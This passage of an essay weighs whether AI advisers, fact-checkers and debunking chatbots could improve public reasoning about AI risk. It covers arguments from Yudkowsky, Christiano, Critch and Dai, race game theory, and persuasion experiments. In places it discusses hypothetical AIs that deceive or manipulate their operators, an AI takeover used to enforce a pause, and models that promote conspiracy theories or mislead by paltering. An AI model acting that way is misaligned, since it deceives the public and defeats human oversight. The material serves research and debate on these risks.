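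An argument may be compelling because the evidence is good, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's equation of compelling arguments with manipulation. Ngo had mentioned demonstrations and proofs as well as arguments. Researchers wouldn't need a detailed model of a minister's psychology to show her an AI that lies to its operators whenever it thinks nobody is watching. Yudkowsky's question about waiting suggests they could give this demonstration today, but an AI that behaves this way may not exist yet. Compelling arguments amount to manipulation only if ordinary evidence is too weak to move the people who decide, so that the AI has to rely on skill at persuasion. That may be so, but Yudkowsky doesn't argue for it in the conversation.

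The claim about advice is also too strong when applied to forecasting. A minister can check an AI's record of forecasts without following its reasoning, at least on questions that are answered before she has to act.

Ngo replied more generally that understanding the world and acting on it are partly separate abilities. Natural selection shaped humans to pursue power, while developers train a language model mostly to predict text, so an AI could come to understand a great deal without developing goals of its own. He suggested that training could perhaps produce an AI that spent 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the solution. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators. He expected developers not to find out how to separate the abilities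 in the few months or years available, though he didn't claim it was impossible.

On this reading, the dilemma depends on how useful an AI can become for human judgement before it becomes dangerous, which is an empirical question. Yudkowsky thought that an AGI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and was more worried about one at the level of Einstein. Many of the tools that supporters want, such as fact-checkers and summaries of evidence, might not need an AI anywhere near Einstein's level. Whether these modest tools could change enough decisions is a political question, which Ngo and Yudkowsky did not pursue. Ngo said that they probably disagreed about geopolitics but that discussing it was not the best use of their time.

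### The three-year threshold

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), moderated that conversation. MIRI has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for longer than almost any other organisation. In July 2022, under the username So8res, Soares published *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which put the chance of ruin in the lifetimes of people now alive at more than 90 per cent. By "disjunctive" he means that there are many separate ways to fail. He thinks humanity will survive only if, among other things, a leading organisation has enough time to make its AI safe, its managers can tell real solutions from fake ones, its staff keep the technology from leaking, and no government gets in the way.

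Soares sees that he cannot simply multiply the chances of all these successes together. Like the developers in the table, they are not really independent, because a world that manages one well would probably manage others well too. He therefore says that the one variable he knows could defeat his whole argument is whether humanity will rapidly become "much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else".

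He doubts that it will. He cites COVID-19, when the US federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. Given that response, he thinks it is wishful thinking to hope that an AI accident will wake people up. Shulman uses some of the same failures to show how much a trusted AI adviser could have helped. No government had such an adviser at the time, so the pandemic can't settle their disagreement, but it does show that a warning alone may not produce a competent response.

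In the comments on Soares's post, one reader concluded from his remark about competence that people should push to make humanity more competent at everything that affects the outcome, including policy and coordination. The reader wrote that this would normally be close to impossible, but that AI should get better at helping people reason and plan as it approaches AGI, which makes the task "only very hard". The reader guessed Soares's objections were that any system that helped enough would be dangerous, and that better reasoning by some actors would not solve the problem of coordinating all of them.

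Someone suggested in reply that speed mattered more than either. On this account, what matters most is the time between when AI can dramatically improve institutions and when it threatens everyone's existence. If that is less than about three years, making humanity more competent is not a workable route to safety, because it is hard to imagine large institutions changing faster than that, even with AI's help. Somebody else pointed out that the online forum LessWrong was meant to improve human reasoning for much the same purpose. The answer was that, if so, it had been "a laughable failure", an insular community discussing strange things nobody had ever heard of.

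The three-year figure is one commenter's guess, but it gives a vague worry about speed a specific threshold. It seems most reasonable for reforms such as setting up a new agency and staffing it with people who know how to use AI forecasts. A single decision can be made much faster, as in early 2020, when governments that had moved slowly for weeks closed schools and borders within days. A shorter window would rule out rebuilding institutions, but it might still leave time for a minister who already trusted her advisers to refuse a training run. It is also uncertain when the window starts. If AI can improve institutions well before it reaches human level in most areas, the window has already started.

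MIRI's researchers mostly expect AI to spend only a short time near human level. In 2021 Yudkowsky guessed that it would be there for less than five years before it could destroy the world. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* supports such a guess by listing advantages that an AI able to do science could have over people, such as speed, mathematical ability and the option of running on more hardware. Any one of these might be enough for it to overtake them quickly. Several things would have to hold at once for AI to reach human scientific ability and then stay near that level while society adapts.

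In a comment on Soares's post, his colleague Rob Bensinger gave the example of Go. He said the last time a professional player beat the best AI was only a year after the first time an AI beat a professional.

These are good reasons to think that AI will not stop at human level, but weaker reasons to think that it will pass through that level in less than three years. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself in a few days, but much scientific work has to wait for experiments. Another commenter on Soares's post, RAB, objected that it left out the possibility of a slower rise in AI abilities and the possibility of warning shots that lead to a huge effort to avert disaster. Either would give public reasoning more time to improve.

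### From a pivotal act to a government halt

MIRI's view of the danger has not changed, but it now asks governments to halt AI development. *The Problem* says that human extinction is "the default outcome" if they do not step in and do so. In the earlier *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky mentioned a worldwide halt only to say that restraint without one would just buy time, and he emphasized a pivotal act that somebody would carry out with a powerful AI.

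This brings the critics closer to the supporters than the remark about Twitter suggests. Governments are unlikely to halt a valuable technology unless their leaders believe it is extremely dangerous, and *The Problem* is an attempt to persuade people that AI is. MIRI's own proposal therefore depends on informed debate, so MIRI cannot consistently hold that such debate has no part in preventing the catastrophe. It can still say that argument is necessary but that argument from AI tools is too slow or too weak.

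The speed of AI progress remains in dispute. A commenter on *The Problem* complained that MIRI's overall view relies on AI abilities rising very fast. The commenter wrote that it would be far more complicated to say whether an AI takeover was likely if people had three years to work with AI systems near human level before those systems became obviously superintelligent. The commenter on Soares's post also used a three-year threshold, giving up on making humanity more competent if there was less time than that. Neither commenter showed whether the time available will be longer or shorter than three years.

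## The view that many partial measures can add up

Other researchers have gone further than Ngo and rejected Yudkowsky's requirement that a measure stop every dangerous developer by itself. They think several measures could together lower the risk a great deal, even if each lowers it only a little.

### Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin*

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He thinks aligned AI systems (those that do what people intend) could greatly reduce the danger from unaligned ones without any single decisive act.

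Christiano lists three ways they could do this. They could advance research on making later systems safe, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, or use up "free energy", his term for opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. He gives no examples of free energy, but badly protected computers and profitable work that nobody is doing yet would presumably count.

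Of the three measures, only the demonstrations concern public epistemics. Safety research and the race for free energy could go ahead without policymakers changing their minds. Christiano's reply therefore gives more support to the general claim that partial measures can add up than to the case for forecasting and fact-checking tools in particular.

The same is true of Christiano's answer to the capability dilemma, Yudkowsky's claim that an AI strong enough to help would also be strong enough to manipulate people. Christiano expects AI to become useful for research well before it is catastrophically dangerous. He also thinks it will more likely become superhuman at research than at persuasion, because developers will train it mainly for research and give it research tools. This is more encouraging for using AI to do safety research than for using it as an adviser, since advising people is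 closer to persuasion.

Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky gives up on ordinary politics too easily. He argues that governments would see a laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's computers by force as a threat to their existence, because it could impose whatever else it liked. Getting the same restriction through normal policy work would be an unusual success by historical standards, he writes, but it still seems much more likely to him than humanity's survival does to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thinks ruin is close to certain, so the policy success could meet that standard and still be unlikely.

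Christiano concedes that he expects no strong consensus about the danger until AI systems already pose a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year. Even if people did agree, he thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond "in a totally unproductive way". In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence. He adds that halting powerful AI would require a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

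He acknowledges that he states most of his disagreements without arguing for them. His reply shows that someone who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears can still see several routes to safety, but it gives little reason to think that any particular one will work.

### How partial measures combine

Suppose a country adopts four measures: better safety research, forecasts that its leaders trust, tighter security at AI companies and a treaty on the largest training runs. Each one cuts whatever risk remains by 20 per cent. If they work independently, the share of the original risk left at the end is

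0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

An original risk of 10 per cent would fall to about 4 per cent. Each of these measures fails Yudkowsky's test, but together they remove more than half of the risk. But someone who put the original risk at 95 per cent would still face 39 per cent, and might reasonably keep looking for something more decisive.

The calculation is too optimistic if the measures tend to fail together. Suppose that all four depend on whether governments are willing to act on warnings, and that the chance of this is 50 per cent. If governments are willing, each measure cuts the risk by 40 per cent, and if they are not, it does nothing. Each still cuts the risk by 20 per cent on average, but the share that remains is now

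0.5 × 0.6⁴ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.56.

Four more measures of the same kind would bring this down only to 51 per cent, and no number of them could bring it below 50. Raising the chance that governments are willing to act from 50 to 75 per cent would instead bring it down to 35 per cent. Better public epistemics would therefore be worth far more than an ordinary fifth measure if it made governments more willing to act. If it only produced good advice that governments ignored, it would fail along with the other measures. Christiano's fear of an unproductive response is a fear that measures will fail together in this way.

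Multiplication also misleads when an opponent can choose where to attack. Good security at three AI companies does little to stop a thief or hostile AI that can get what it wants from a fourth.

Measures can also do more together than the multiplication suggests. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. Slowing the development of more powerful systems provides that time, so a slowdown and a research programme could be valuable together even if each would be of little use alone.

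### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs a large change of course and that no weak pivotal act exists. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he objects only to relying on a single person, institution or AI system to make the whole change. He calls the safer state of the world a "pivotal outcome" and the combined work of many states and companies to bring it about a "pivotal process".

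Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. One company could impose the system on everybody, or some firms could design the devices while separate governments installed them on their own territory. Critch asks readers to assume the system would make the world safe, because he only wants to compare the two ways of building it.

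Critch thinks a process is safer than a single act, largely because of how other people react to preparations for an act. If a laboratory plans to burn everyone else's GPUs, its rivals will fear that it is about to destroy the world by mistake, and they will hurry to get ahead of it. The laboratory also has to hire people who are willing to violate property laws and national borders, and its chief executive might wonder whether one of them will walk out with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. A process can go ahead piece by piece and gives outsiders less cause for alarm. Critch admits that it requires a great deal of coordination, and he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

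Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Critch's post that the proposal sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked what "way more secure" meant, who would run the devices and monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the example of burning all GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary", and that nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less scary until Critch filled in the details.

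This reply weakens the example more than the distinction. A worldwide shutdown system needs much the same enforcement whoever builds it, so it would still be coercive if many governments shared the work. Critch's point about frightened rivals still holds, because it concerns how they react to one laboratory's plans. But he lacks an example of a pivotal outcome that states could plausibly reach by agreement. Another commenter thought this was the crux, and knew of no proposed process as concrete as the standard example of a pivotal act.

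Rob Bensinger, the MIRI researcher who used the example of Go, argued in the same thread that "safer" can mean either causing less harm oneself or reducing harm overall. The early US ban on COVID-19 tests reduced the harm that tests could cause, but the lack of testing caused much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that refuses to carry out a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but its refusal may make a disaster more likely overall. Bensinger also feared that a process with many participants would slow the most careful developers while careless ones caught up.

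He was willing to discuss pivotal processes, but thought that if humanity is saved, there is only a 2 to 5 per cent chance that one will be how it happens. The commenter arguing against him gave pivotal acts about the same chance of being the solution, and complained that searching for them leads people to ignore small shifts that could add up, such as a process with an 80 per cent chance of getting 20 per cent of AI developers a year to take safety seriously.

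If that process persuaded 20 per cent of the remaining developers each year, about a third would still be unpersuaded after five years. That would be useless if safety depended on every developer's voluntary restraint, but it could still be valuable if the persuaded two-thirds then supported a law that bound the rest.

### AI advisers that recommend restraint

A newer proposal is for AI systems themselves to help make the case for restraint. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai (2026) discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. He suggests that AIs with enough strategic competence, meaning the ability to judge large and long-range plans, might realise that this is too dangerous because they are not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to control what comes next. They could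 then advise people to pause, or help them do so.

Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, had hoped to make AIs better at philosophy so that they could guide humanity through the whole transition. He now thinks that may be too hard. Strategy has some of the same difficulties, because grand plans get little real-world feedback and people have to judge the answers. But it is clearer what good strategy is, and developers can build on the smaller-scale planning they already know how to train.

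Other writers have suggested that AIs should refuse to do research that makes AI more powerful. Dai objects that the AIs may not have the judgement to refuse, just as many human researchers do not refuse. He also argues that a company would regard refusal as a fault and could probably remove it with standard training methods. He prefers AIs that argue for a pause and work with people to get one.

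The plan depends on those AIs being aligned. Dai warns that if they are not, better strategy could help them take over. His proposal therefore suits someone who trusts AI at about human level but worries about the more capable AI that follows. Yudkowsky expects AI to spend little time near human level, which would leave only a short period for such advice to help.

Commenters on Dai's post raised two further difficulties. The first was that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is unwise, but they lack the power to coordinate the world. An AI that only gave advice would lack it too, and the commenter expected that in most cases where AIs did hold back, they would succeed only because they had taken over. The second was that developers' training might bias AI systems against accurate assessments of the risk.

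Someone more hopeful thought that advising people on whether to slow down AI development might not require much strategic skill. He imagined putting the question to GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released. The answer he imagined was that the people with the most relevant expertise disagree dramatically about whether AI will be safe, so anyone unwilling to accept at least a 20 per cent chance of disaster should probably slow down. A cautious person could reach the same conclusion without an AI, so the model would be useful mainly for reaching people who would not listen to the experts themselves.

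Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, puts more weight on this wide reach. His argument requires that people turn to AI advisers they trust, that the advisers deserve that trust because they use reliable methods, and that different advisers share enough of those methods for their users to trust one another's reasoning. If runaway self-improvement is dangerous, such advisers would tell everyone so, and humanity could coordinate around that answer.

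Goldhaber describes two ways this might happen. In one, almost everybody has a trustworthy adviser, and each person realises that everybody else is hearing much the same thing. People who had kept their doubts to themselves then speak up, and a worldwide supermajority against the race stops it. In the other, every government has good advice about the strategic situation, so each understands what its possible moves would lead to and knows that its rivals understand this too.

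The first scenario is weakest at the step from public agreement to an actual halt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent thought it was advancing too slowly. That majority had not stopped the companies. Wider agreement might still matter if it changed elections or included people in rival states, but Goldhaber doesn't explain how the public's preference would become binding.

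Goldhaber says that nobody should build the advisers to recommend a pause, because people would stop trusting them if their makers had chosen the answer beforehand. He also warns that advisers might flatter their users or repeat the biases of the companies that make them, and that people may be unable to check whether the advice is wise. He adds that trustworthy advisers might take so much longer to build than clever ones that they would arrive too late.

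### When some listen and others race

Goldhaber also worries that some groups will listen to cautious advisers while others race ahead, which would turn what game theorists call a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather hunt the stag, but only if they can rely on the other to help. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other chooses, although both would be better off if neither betrayed.

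*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that a race to superintelligence can be either game, depending on how likely the winner's AI is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose two leaders can each pause or build. They score a joint pause as 0, winning as 10, losing as −10 and a catastrophe as −90. If both build, each is equally likely to win. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, a leader who builds while her rival pauses has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. In each cell below, the first number is her payoff and the second is her rival's.

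| Catastrophe risk 5% | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| She pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| She builds | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. By building, a leader gets 5 instead of 0 if her rival pauses, and −4.5 instead of −14 if her rival builds. Both leaders therefore build, and both do worse than if they had both paused. With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

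| Catastrophe risk 20% | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| She pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| She builds | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now she prefers to pause if her rival pauses, since 0 is better than −10. She still prefers to build if her rival builds, since −18 is better than −26. This is a stag hunt, and a joint pause is stable as long as each leader trusts the other to keep to it.

The game changes when the chance of catastrophe passes *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad a catastrophe is, both compared with a joint pause. Here that is 10 / 100, or 10 per cent. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1 per cent. Finnveden's guess that countries would stop racing at about 20 per cent fits this formula if leaders think a takeover is four times as bad as winning is good. One commenter on the post noted that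 a leader who hopes superintelligence will save her from dying of old age may value winning much more. If she values it as much as she fears catastrophe, the threshold is 50 per cent.

Crossing the threshold doesn't end the race by itself. Let *r* be the probability the leader assigns to her rival pausing. With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, pausing is worth −26(1 − *r*) to her and building is worth −10*r* − 18(1 − *r*), so she should pause if *r* is above 0.44. With an 11 per cent chance, *r* would have to be about 0.9. A leader who thinks catastrophe is more likely therefore needs less trust in her rival before she pauses. In this model, better forecasts and better verification are partial measures that reinforce each other.

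Goldhaber's worry applies when only one leader has good advice. Suppose the true risk is 20 per cent and one leader's adviser tells her so, but her rival believes it is 5 per cent. Her rival will build whatever she does. If she knows this, she expects −26 if she doesn't build and −18 if she does, so she builds as well. Both leaders end up building, as in a prisoner's dilemma, even though her advice was correct and she believed it.

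Researchers who use other models also stress shared beliefs. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and that each can choose only between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Cooperation becomes more stable when both countries think the risks of speed outweigh the advantage of being first, although they may still race. This suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until coordination rests on common knowledge of the risks, where each country knows them and knows that the other does too.

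Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons governments give for racing to build superintelligence make cooperation the better strategy for each side. If superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a race would raise the risk of both war between great powers and loss of control over the AI.

Common knowledge between rival governments is hard for AI advisers to create. The American president may trust an American model and the Chinese leadership a Chinese one. Even if both models give the same warning, each government has to believe that the other has heard it and taken it seriously. Shulman's proposal that political opponents check each other's models might help, but rival governments would have to give each other far more access to their AI systems than two parties in one country would.

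## Can AI move public belief towards the truth?

AI advice could give rival leaders and their voters a shared view of the danger, but that would help only if the view were roughly correct. An AI that could persuade people of anything equally well would spread whatever its owners believed. The tools for the general public offer the most evidence on this point, because some of them already run on a large social network and researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people.

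### How the tools would work

Forethought's design sketches describe a "rhetoric highlighting" tool that marks up a text as someone reads or writes it. The software would split the text into separate claims, including implied ones, and fetch the relevant passages from any cited works. Classifiers would look for faults such as selective quotation, a misused statistic or a citation that does not support the claim. The software would estimate how much each fault matters and show only the most useful highlights, to avoid filling the page with warnings. Hovering over a highlight would bring up a one-line explanation.

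Running the software all the time would be expensive. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences. If the software uses a language model five times per sentence, with 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each time, an hour's reading takes 3 million tokens. Forethought puts the cost at a dollar or more, and perhaps hundreds of dollars with the best models. It therefore expects the first users to be people with a lot at stake in a text, such as journalists, peer reviewers and legislative staff.

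Context notes are cheaper because the cost of each one is split among many readers. Under the proposal to extend community notes to the whole internet, each AI-written note would link to a longer report with sources, and readers' reactions would later show whether the software was right to predict that they would find the note helpful. Forethought guesses that checking a tweet-length text would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader if 10,000 people read it.

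The reliability record, which would rate public figures on their past statements, is harder to design than to pay for. Many statements are vague, so Forethought suggests scoring each plausible meaning and taking a weighted average. If a minister said that a tax would "hurt small firms", and she was right on meanings that carried 70 per cent of the weight, she would get 0.7 for that claim. People could also protect their scores by saying only dull things or by deleting old mistakes, so the software would track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones.

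For controversial subjects, Forethought's best guess is that users should choose which sources count as reliable, or that the software should mark the subject as disputed. Letting users choose would make the record less useful where people most need it. Two voters who trusted different newspapers could look up the same politician and get opposite ratings, and each would become more confident.

### AI fact-checkers on X

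In 2022, Yudkowsky's example of a useless safety measure was a language model that posted well-informed arguments on Twitter. Something close to it now exists. In September 2025, X (formerly Twitter) began to let AI systems propose community notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the notes programme at SpaceXAI, describe the results in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Their own AI writer produced 52 per cent of the notes X showed users over four weeks in June 2026. Of the posts that carried a note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI systems and 30 per cent only from people.

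The process starts when users request a note on a post or publicly ask Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. The AI writer picks posts that seem likely to earn a note. Two versions of Grok research each post, and each version drafts up to three notes. Filters discard drafts that look weak or badly sourced. Human volunteers rate the rest, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. An AI writer's daily quota depends on the percentage of its notes that succeed minus the percentage that raters reject. At 10 per cent it may submit 50 notes a day, and at 20 per cent it may submit 500.

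This is a company's account of its own product, but outsiders have run a similar test. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI writer and ran it on X for three months from November 2025. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes by people on the same posts. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), the AI's notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human ones among politically neutral raters and raters on the left, but only about 0.01 higher among raters on the right.

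X nevertheless showed a smaller share of the AI's notes than of the human notes, 13 per cent compared with 18 per cent. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. Their AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first and had longer to collect ratings. When they counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes again scored slightly higher on X's measure of helpfulness, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

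These ratings measure readers' approval, which may differ from accuracy. Older research that Miller and colleagues cite is somewhat reassuring. One group found that 97 per cent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and another found that reposts of a misleading post fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared on it. But both groups studied notes from before X admitted AI writers, and people who don't repost a claim may still believe it.

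Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft some Community Notes, which volunteers then improve through ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

Many users skip the notes and ask a chatbot directly. *Fact-check?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports about 1.56 million English-language requests for Grok or a rival, Perplexity, to check a post between February and September 2025. Three professional fact-checkers also rated 188 posts for the study. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3 per cent). But the fact-checkers disagreed so often that agreement with them is a poor test of truth. The people who asked Grok leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. If that pattern persists, supporters of each party may end up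 relying on different chatbots to check facts.

Grok's answers also have a small audience. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 requests from the chatbot's first three months on the site. Only 18 per cent asked it to verify something, while 37 per cent asked for general information and others wanted a joke or support in an argument. About 77 per cent of the users in the sample used Grok only once. Its replies usually arrived before any community note, but hardly anyone but the person who asked saw them.

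Community notes reward agreement between people with different politics, and an earlier experiment used AI to seek agreement more directly. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on several thousand people in Britain. The mediator read the private opinions of a small group's members, drafted a statement they might all accept, and revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. But a group can agree on something false, so this result doesn't show that AI makes beliefs more accurate. To test that, researchers need to start with claims they know to be false.

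### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and the evidence for it, then talked to a language model that either tried to refute it or discussed something else. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average when the AI tried to refute the theory, and almost no change occurred in the other group. The effect was still there two months later. Psychologists had previously found such beliefs very hard to change. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) summarises later experiments by the same group, which suggested that the AI was persuasive mainly because of the facts and evidence it gave. It was effective even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

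Conspiracy theories about the moon landing are easy to rebut because people have spent decades collecting evidence against them. The 2026 paper tests a harder case, in which little evidence exists yet. The team recruited 472 Americans within days of the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, in July 2024, and 1,042 within days of the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All of them suspected a conspiracy. Some discussed their theory with an AI that argued against it, some read a list of known facts, and some talked to the AI about an unrelated subject.

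After both events, belief fell by about 7 points more on a 0-to-100 scale in the first group than in the group with the unrelated subject. The conversation also reduced belief by about 6 points more than the list of facts did. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on advice to wait for it. This made people doubt their own theory more but did not increase their trust in the official explanation.

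The team then looked for lasting effects on how people interpreted the next shocking event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property. People who had talked with the debunking AI had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the team asked 872 of the participants about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, and found no difference between those who had talked with the debunking AI and those who hadn't. But those who had talked with it scored about 3 points lower on a measure of general conspiracy thinking. An AI conversation may make someone slightly more careful for a month or two, but the evidence is mixed.

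Persuading people about the danger from advanced AI is more like debunking a new conspiracy theory than an old one, because the decisive evidence does not exist yet. An honest AI would often have to argue for caution instead of citing a fact that settles the matter. The experiments suggest that it could still shift some people's beliefs this way, but by less than when it can draw on a lot of settled evidence.

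### The same skill used for falsehood

Those experiments tested only AI that argued for the better-supported view. Supporters need persuasion to be asymmetric, which Finnveden measures by comparing how well an AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, he cited a test called "web of lies", in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things. A much larger test has since produced less encouraging results.

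Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which left room for belief to move in either direction. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the team measured belief before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. In a separate check, 91 per cent of the theories were rated false and 2 per cent true, so a fall in belief was nearly always a move towards the truth.

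The table gives the average change in points. The last column divides the fall by the rise, so a number above 1 means the AI moved people further towards the truth than away from it.

| AI model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | Fall ÷ rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
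| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 0.9 |

Truth had no consistent advantage when the models were free to lie. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories almost every time the researchers told it to. But a simple instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left the model nearly as good at debunking. The model failed to promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to, often arguing against the theory once it had begun to list accurate facts.

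GPT-5.2, a newer model, behaved this way without any such instruction. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of cases, and belief fell by 14 points. Asymmetric persuasion therefore seems to depend on how a company trains and instructs its model, so honest people cannot count on the truth being easier to defend.

Even the truthful GPT-4o raised belief in mostly false theories by 4.6 points. It did this by paltering, or misleading people with true statements, for example by citing suspicious details without the context that explains them. A fact-checker might find nothing to correct in such a conversation. The rhetoric overlay is meant to catch this, but it would have to assess what a writer had left out, which is harder than checking what the text says.

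Costello and colleagues found that truth had some advantages. Arguing against a theory produced large changes of mind more often than arguing for one. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, and 7 per cent moved that far towards one. When the AI had argued for a theory, a second conversation correcting its false claims more than reversed the effect. The team also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After a conversation promoting the theory, it rose by at most 9 points, even with models that had changed people's private beliefs a great deal. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of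 a lie from person to person.

The value of these advantages depends on how much each side talks. Suppose an honest conversation moves belief by *a* points and a dishonest one by *b*, and dishonest conversations are *k* times as common. Belief moves towards the truth overall only if *a* / *b* is greater than *k*. At the truthful GPT-4o's ratio of 2.4, dishonest conversations would have to be more than 2.4 times as common to move belief away from the truth. At a ratio of 0.9, they would do so even if both kinds were equally common. Liars would not choose the truthful version, so the higher ratio would hold only if every capable model people could get had the same restriction.

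### Why persuasion and accuracy come apart

That restriction would be hard to impose on everyone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers took a small model that anyone can download and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of several replies. Its effect on opinion rose from about 6 percentage points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o that cost far more to build. A campaign could therefore avoid a large company's safeguards without losing much persuasive power.

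The experiments also showed that telling a model to present many facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. A model told to present facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the listener added less than half a point on average. Current models seem to get most of their persuasive power from the number of claims they can fit into a conversation. This method is cruder than the deep understanding of each person's mind that Yudkowsky suggests when he equates an AI that can produce compelling arguments with one that is superhumanly good at manipulation.

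But the same methods made the models less accurate. When the team told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use a lot of information, the share of its claims that passed fact-checking fell from 78 to 62 per cent. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. So a developer could in principle remove the errors without making the model less persuasive, but one who cared only about persuasion would have no reason to.

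A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion on British policy questions by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Practising against the AI did not help the debaters enough to match it. They matched it only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

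People in that study could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on the public to notice which AI adviser is honest. Somebody else has to check the advisers' claims, through outside tests or software that does so as the claims appear, and people then have to trust the checker.

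### Drift from the truth and undeserved trust

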